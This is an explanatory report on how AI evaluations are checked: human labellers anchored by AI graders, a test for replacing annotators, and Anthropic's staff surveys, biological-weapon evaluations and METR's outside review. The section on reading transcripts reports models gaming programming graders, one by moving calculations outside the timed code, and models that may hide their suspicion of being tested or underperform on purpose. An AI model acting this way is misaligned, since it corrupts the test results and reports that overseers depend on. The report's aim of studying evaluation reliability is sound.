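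The share of GPT-4's proposed tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% when they saw no suggestions to 38% when the tags were already highlighted. The share that a majority chose rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to score GPT-4's own tagging with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong tags or misses right ones. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without help and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotations without suggestions and 19 with them.

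These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, so experts with a clear rule might resist better. But even partial influence would spoil the correction. Suppose the experts in the worked example see grader A's verdicts and accept half of its mistakes. They label six of its false flags "violations" and two of its misses "harmless", so they report 22 violations instead of 18. Grader A now appears to make 6 false flags and 2 misses. The corrected rate moves further from the truth, from 9% to 11%, but looks more precise because the standard error at full weight falls from 2.0 points to 1.4.

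More labels of this kind would shrink the standard error without removing the bias. The remedy is blinded review. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person and the grader agreed closely on which answers were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.86. A simple text-matching detector had missed most of the unsafe answers. Blind labels can expose such a failure because the labeller hasn't been influenced by the detector's verdicts.

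### When a grader may replace a person

These corrections assume that experts will keep labelling a sample. A tester may also want to know whether an AI grader could take the place of one of the people on a labelling team. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 examples:

1. Set one person's labels aside.
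2. For each example, check whether the grader or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. Calculate how often the grader does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the grader.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
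5. The grader beats that person if its figure is higher by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat this for each person, with a statistical adjustment for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance makes the test more lenient than it sounds. Suppose an expert and a grader do equally well on 80 of 100 transcripts, the expert does better on 12, and the grader does better on 8. The expert's figure is then 0.92 and the grader's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the grader clearly beats the expert under the test, even though it did slightly worse on the transcripts. With an allowance of 0.1, the result is inconclusive. Passing therefore means the grader is not much worse than a person, given the difference in cost. A safety tester worried about missed dangers should choose a smaller allowance, or none.

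Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied within datasets. In one, experts rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to LGBTQ teenagers on ten qualities. All six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four other qualities, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A tester should therefore run the test separately for each judgment the grader will make.

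Rare violations are also a problem for this test. If one of the 100 transcripts is a violation and every expert flags it, a grader that never flags anything ties with each expert on 99 transcripts and loses on one, so it would easily pass the basic test. Calderon and colleagues offer a version for unbalanced labels, and a tester could also add known violations to the set. The test works poorly when experts disagree a lot, because the remaining experts' labels then give no stable target, and good graders may fail.

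Safety researchers sometimes use a simpler check, the correlation between automated graders' ratings and people's. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI graders rated how unsafe a model's reasoning and final answers were, and three people rated 80 samples. The graders' ratings correlated with people's at 0.80 for reasoning and 0.82 for final answers, slightly higher than the correlations among the people themselves (0.74 and 0.78). This is encouraging, but graders can correlate well with people and still be systematically too strict or too lenient.

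For the same reason, a grader that agrees well with people still needs correcting. Arawjo averaged the scores that six AI graders gave to 860 essays written by English learners on four topics. On a random sample of 120 essays, 30 per topic, the graders' agreement with trained raters had a kappa of 0.66, which researchers commonly call "substantial". Yet the AI scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The graders had been slightly generous on one topic and slightly harsh on another. When Arawjo used the 120 human labels to correct the AI scores, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

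## Staff surveys and expert review in decisions to release AI models

Before releasing a model, a developer has to turn test scores, experts' ratings and staff opinion into one decision. Anthropic publishes long accounts of how it does this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets danger thresholds and requires stronger protections for models that cross them. For Claude Opus 4.5, one internal team tested the model and summarised the results, and another team criticised the summary. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the decision. Anthropic doesn't describe a formula for combining the evidence. OpenAI and Google have also promised to track dangerous abilities, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that the companies' tasks and criteria differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

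### Tests that could only rule danger out

Anthropic built its automated research tests to show that a model was not yet dangerous. A low score rules out danger because a model that can't speed up a piece of machine-learning code can't replace the person who writes such code. But researchers also choose what to work on and keep projects going for weeks, so a high score doesn't show that a model could replace them. Once models pass the tests, the scores are little help in judging how close the danger is. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of tests, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out danger. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated research tests.

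Anthropic didn't run these tests on Mythos 5.1, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published in September. The company concluded that the model could not replace its research staff, mainly because employees had used it extensively in their own work and it didn't seem close to being able to. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It had surveyed its staff about three earlier models before it came to rely on this kind of judgment.

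### Three staff surveys

For the first two surveys, the threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely.

| | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 0 | 2 | 1 |
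| Said it might do so after three months of improvements to the software around it | – | 3 (more likely than not) | 4 (a 50% chance) |
| Follow-up with respondents | None reported | With the five in the two rows above | None |

The Opus 4.5 survey respondents spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic's rule was to count the survey as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could fully automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its effect on productivity was below threefold. None of them thought it could, and the median estimate was twofold, a 100% gain.

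Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6, although its decision now rested mainly on the survey. It said only that it would expect many yes answers if a model had crossed the threshold. Eleven of the 16 respondents thought the model was unlikely to become a replacement within three months. Anthropic contacted the other five because several had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. It reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

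That count was wrong. METR, the nonprofit behind the study of software maintainers, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that relied on the survey. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) lists the miscount as a significant issue. In the corrected count, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

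Even with an accurate count, contacting only the people who said yes biases the result toward no. Suppose 10 of 20 employees would say yes after careful thought, but one in five on each side misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then records ten yes answers and ten no answers, with two mistakes in each group. If the developer rechecks only the yes answers, it corrects two of them and the yes total drops to eight. Rechecking everyone would also correct the two mistaken no answers, so the total would stay at ten.

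Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion under the Opus 4.5 rule without the follow-up, because only five of the 16 answers were yes, fewer than half, and the median productivity gain was again 100%. It could have published the original answers and applied a fixed rule instead of asking employees to reconsider. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did leave the answers unchanged, though it said it suspected the numbers would go down after a clarifying conversation.

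### What the surveys could show

METR raised a more basic objection to the Opus 4.6 survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at 1%. A 40% chance would be weak support for the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

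METR also thought the survey's wording might steer employees. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs to the decision, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees also have a stake in whether their company can release its model, but they may still overestimate how much it helps them. In the Mythos Preview survey, staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR suspects was too high.

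The small samples make it hard to compare models. If the 16 respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey had been a random sample of technical staff, five yes answers would be compatible with 11% to 59% of the staff agreeing. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, yet about the same share of respondents said yes or gave it an even chance (five of 18, compared with five of 16 before the follow-up). The surveys distinguished these two models no better than the tests they were meant to replace, but the wording and the respondents changed, so the results don't prove that staff saw no difference.

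Anthropic tried a survey because it thought that measuring a model's effect on real work could be cheaper and more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. It widened the second survey because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Anthropic had also made the decision less important by promising a written argument, for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, that the model was unlikely to cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. Crossing the threshold would have required the same argument.

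That last reason is a good defence of the release decision but not of the Risk Report, where Anthropic used the same survey as its main evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing level of protection, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

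METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on evidence from public use rather than on the survey. After months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research, though this kind of evidence is not available when a model is first released.

### A new test and a disputed score

For later models, Anthropic developed an automated test called CoBench. A model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. An AI grader compares the model's answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model cannot replace them.

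Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests the lower score may be an artifact of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations for the same computing budget. Testers could check this by making the investigations equally long, but they have not yet done so.

Outsiders can check less of the evidence on the overall pace of research. Anthropic removed many of its indicators from the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report because it considers them sensitive.

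### Conflicting evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had evidence from software, specialists and trials with volunteers.

| Evidence | Result | Result that Anthropic would treat as notable | Reached? |
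|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
| Virology questions with images | 0.574 | 0.221, the experts' average | Yes |
| Evading the checks of DNA suppliers | Not reliable | Working designs for all ten pathogens | No |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of 57 skilled people, worse than the best | Either level | First level only |
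| Specialists' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median 2, nobody gave 4 | Median 2 for CB-1, a third of experts giving 4 for CB-2 | CB-1 only |
| Biologists writing a laboratory protocol for a known virus | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | Fewer than 1.8 | No |
| Ten biologists planning a catastrophic scenario | No plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed | One such plan | No |

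Anthropic weighed the evidence differently for the two thresholds. It wasn't sure that the model had crossed CB-1, but applied the matching safeguards anyway. For CB-2, it gave most weight to the specialists, who found the model good at summarising published research but poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. The planning trial supported their assessment, because every plan had serious flaws. Anthropic therefore treated the high automated scores as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient.

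That is a reasonable way to read tests of isolated skills, and the automated tests had faults of their own. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass all six tasks in a computational biology test. Anthropic had dropped that test by the time of Mythos Preview, partly because of concerns about its scoring software.

The trials with people are weaker evidence than they appear to be. In the protocol trial, six biologists had only the internet and 12 had Mythos Preview. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise earlier trials of this kind by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples and missing control groups. They argue that failing to detect a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should be large enough to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time. A developer that reports no worrying effect should also show that the true effect probably lies within limits it set beforehand.

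Anthropic also changed its limits. For Opus 4.5, it had said in advance that fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the protocol trial, or scores more than twice those of the control group, would be an important signal. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 failures and scored 1.97 times as high as the controls. With groups of about ten, that score is practically at the limit. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have been an important signal under the old limit, but by then Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8.

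Anthropic had warned that it might change these limits, and it had a good argument for doing so, since a single critical failure would probably ruin the procedure. The change also made little difference to the safeguards, because Anthropic already treated Mythos Preview as if it had crossed CB-1. Still, readers who see only the new limit can't tell that the model passed the old one, so a developer that changes a limit should report the result against both.

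The protocol trial also tested the model working alone. It averaged 4.0 critical failures in five attempts, against 4.3 for the biologists it assisted. With so few attempts the difference means little, but there is no sign that a biologist without weapons expertise improved on the model's own performance.

### The same dispute five months later

Anthropic also changed its definition of CB-2. With Mythos Preview, it admitted that many models already gave "significant help" if its policy was read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September 2026, to meet the definition, a model had to be able to substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

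One exercise with Mythos 5.1 came close to testing this directly. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

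It still concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. The best support for this is a difference between two groups who tried to plan a biological attack with the model. Weapons and virology specialists rated their own plans as largely feasible. Plans by Anthropic's science fellows were only marginally feasible, because they had significant gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements. The model also made errors of scale and guessed at quantities, which users who knew enough to challenge it were more likely to notice. So the most dangerous task seems to have required an expert working with the model, even though the model helped generalists a lot with an easier task.

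The crop exercise doesn't refute that conclusion, since it involved only five teams, made up of ordinary specialists rather than world leaders. But Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the evidence against CB-2. The attack planners generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, and Anthropic suspects that this version had worse scientific judgment, so the released model may be somewhat more capable than the planners found. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence. It also put stricter limits on biology research than it had for Opus 5, which provide some protection if its assessment is wrong.

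### Reading the transcripts

A score often doesn't show how a model reached its answers. On one competition mathematics problem, Opus 4.5 added 27,903 and 32,768, which makes 60,671, and wrote down 237. The right answer is 237, so a grader that checks only the final answer would mark it correct. Anthropic took the sudden jump as a sign that the model had memorised the answer.

Anthropic's staff also found by reading transcripts that Opus 4.5 had broken the rules of a programming test. The grader hadn't rejected the forbidden shortcuts, so the scores were too high. Claude later caught the same kind of violation automatically when it reviewed Opus 4.6's transcripts. Mythos Preview then used new tricks, such as moving its calculations outside the part of a program that the grader timed. Anthropic excluded runs with such problems, and people checked every top-scoring run. Checking the top runs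 is a good use of reviewers' time when the developer reports a model's best score, because faults in other runs can't inflate that score, but it would not reveal a model that did badly on purpose.

Reading transcripts matters even more in automated alignment audits, where one AI model tests another in staged situations and a grader scores its behaviour. If the model's written reasoning shows that it suspected a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere, but the grader may give the same score whether or not it did. A model may also suspect a test without writing so. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, so a transcript with no sign of suspicion is less reassuring than it would be for a model with less control.

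How often reviewers overturn an AI grader's verdicts depends on which transcripts they read. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model look for refusals and deliberate underperformance in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its danger tests. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses on the transcripts it flagged as suspicious. A full count of the verdicts overturned in this review would still leave out the cases the grader missed.

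After discovering that contractors had been using its models with the biological safeguards off, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search their conversations for harmful content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

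The grader flagged harmful content, which a harmless exercise can contain, while the staff looked for people who meant harm. The staff also read only 92 of the flagged transcripts, so calling the result an overturn rate of 100% would be misleading. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired an attacker to do red-teaming, so the red-teaming label alone doesn't make a transcript safe. Finding nothing in 30 of the 378 is still compatible with about 35 bad ones in the full set.

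### What outside reviewers see

METR saw more of the evidence behind the February 2026 Risk Report than the public did. It received the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its research pace. METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, but saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard to change their answers. For an earlier report, Anthropic (2025) had shown METR every passage it removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate.

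METR's review was not blinded, because the finished argument it assessed already included the conclusion. The radiologists who saw an earlier verdict before giving their own were in a similar position. METR's examination of Mythos 5.1 before release was also only partly independent. It ran three tests of its own over ten working days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It noted that the weakness it found in the model's judgment matched the employee's impressions. That agreement gives the finding some support, but less than fully separate evidence would.

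Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Opus 4.5 before its release. Anthropic said they would receive a lightly redacted copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities, but did not say whether they would reach their own conclusions before reading it. Anthropic also described CAISI's biological red-teaming of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without giving the results.

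METR records its disagreements with Anthropic more openly. It separates faults in the reasoning from faults in how Anthropic presented the evidence, and grades each as minor, significant or critical. It also states whether it agrees with each main claim. In the February review, it agreed with four of the five claims but was uncertain about the claim that ruling out full automation of research is enough to call the risk low. METR thinks AI could speed up research dangerously while people still choose the direction of that research.

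METR found no critical issues, but this is weaker evidence that Anthropic's argument was good than it seems. METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion, and METR had other evidence that the conclusion was right. Without that evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have called some of the same faults critical.

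METR published two versions of the review, so readers can see what the review changed. One covers the report as METR received it, and the other leaves out the miscounted survey answer and another fault that METR expected Anthropic to correct. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, which means readers can't be sure of seeing every critical review. It made no redactions, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block a review.
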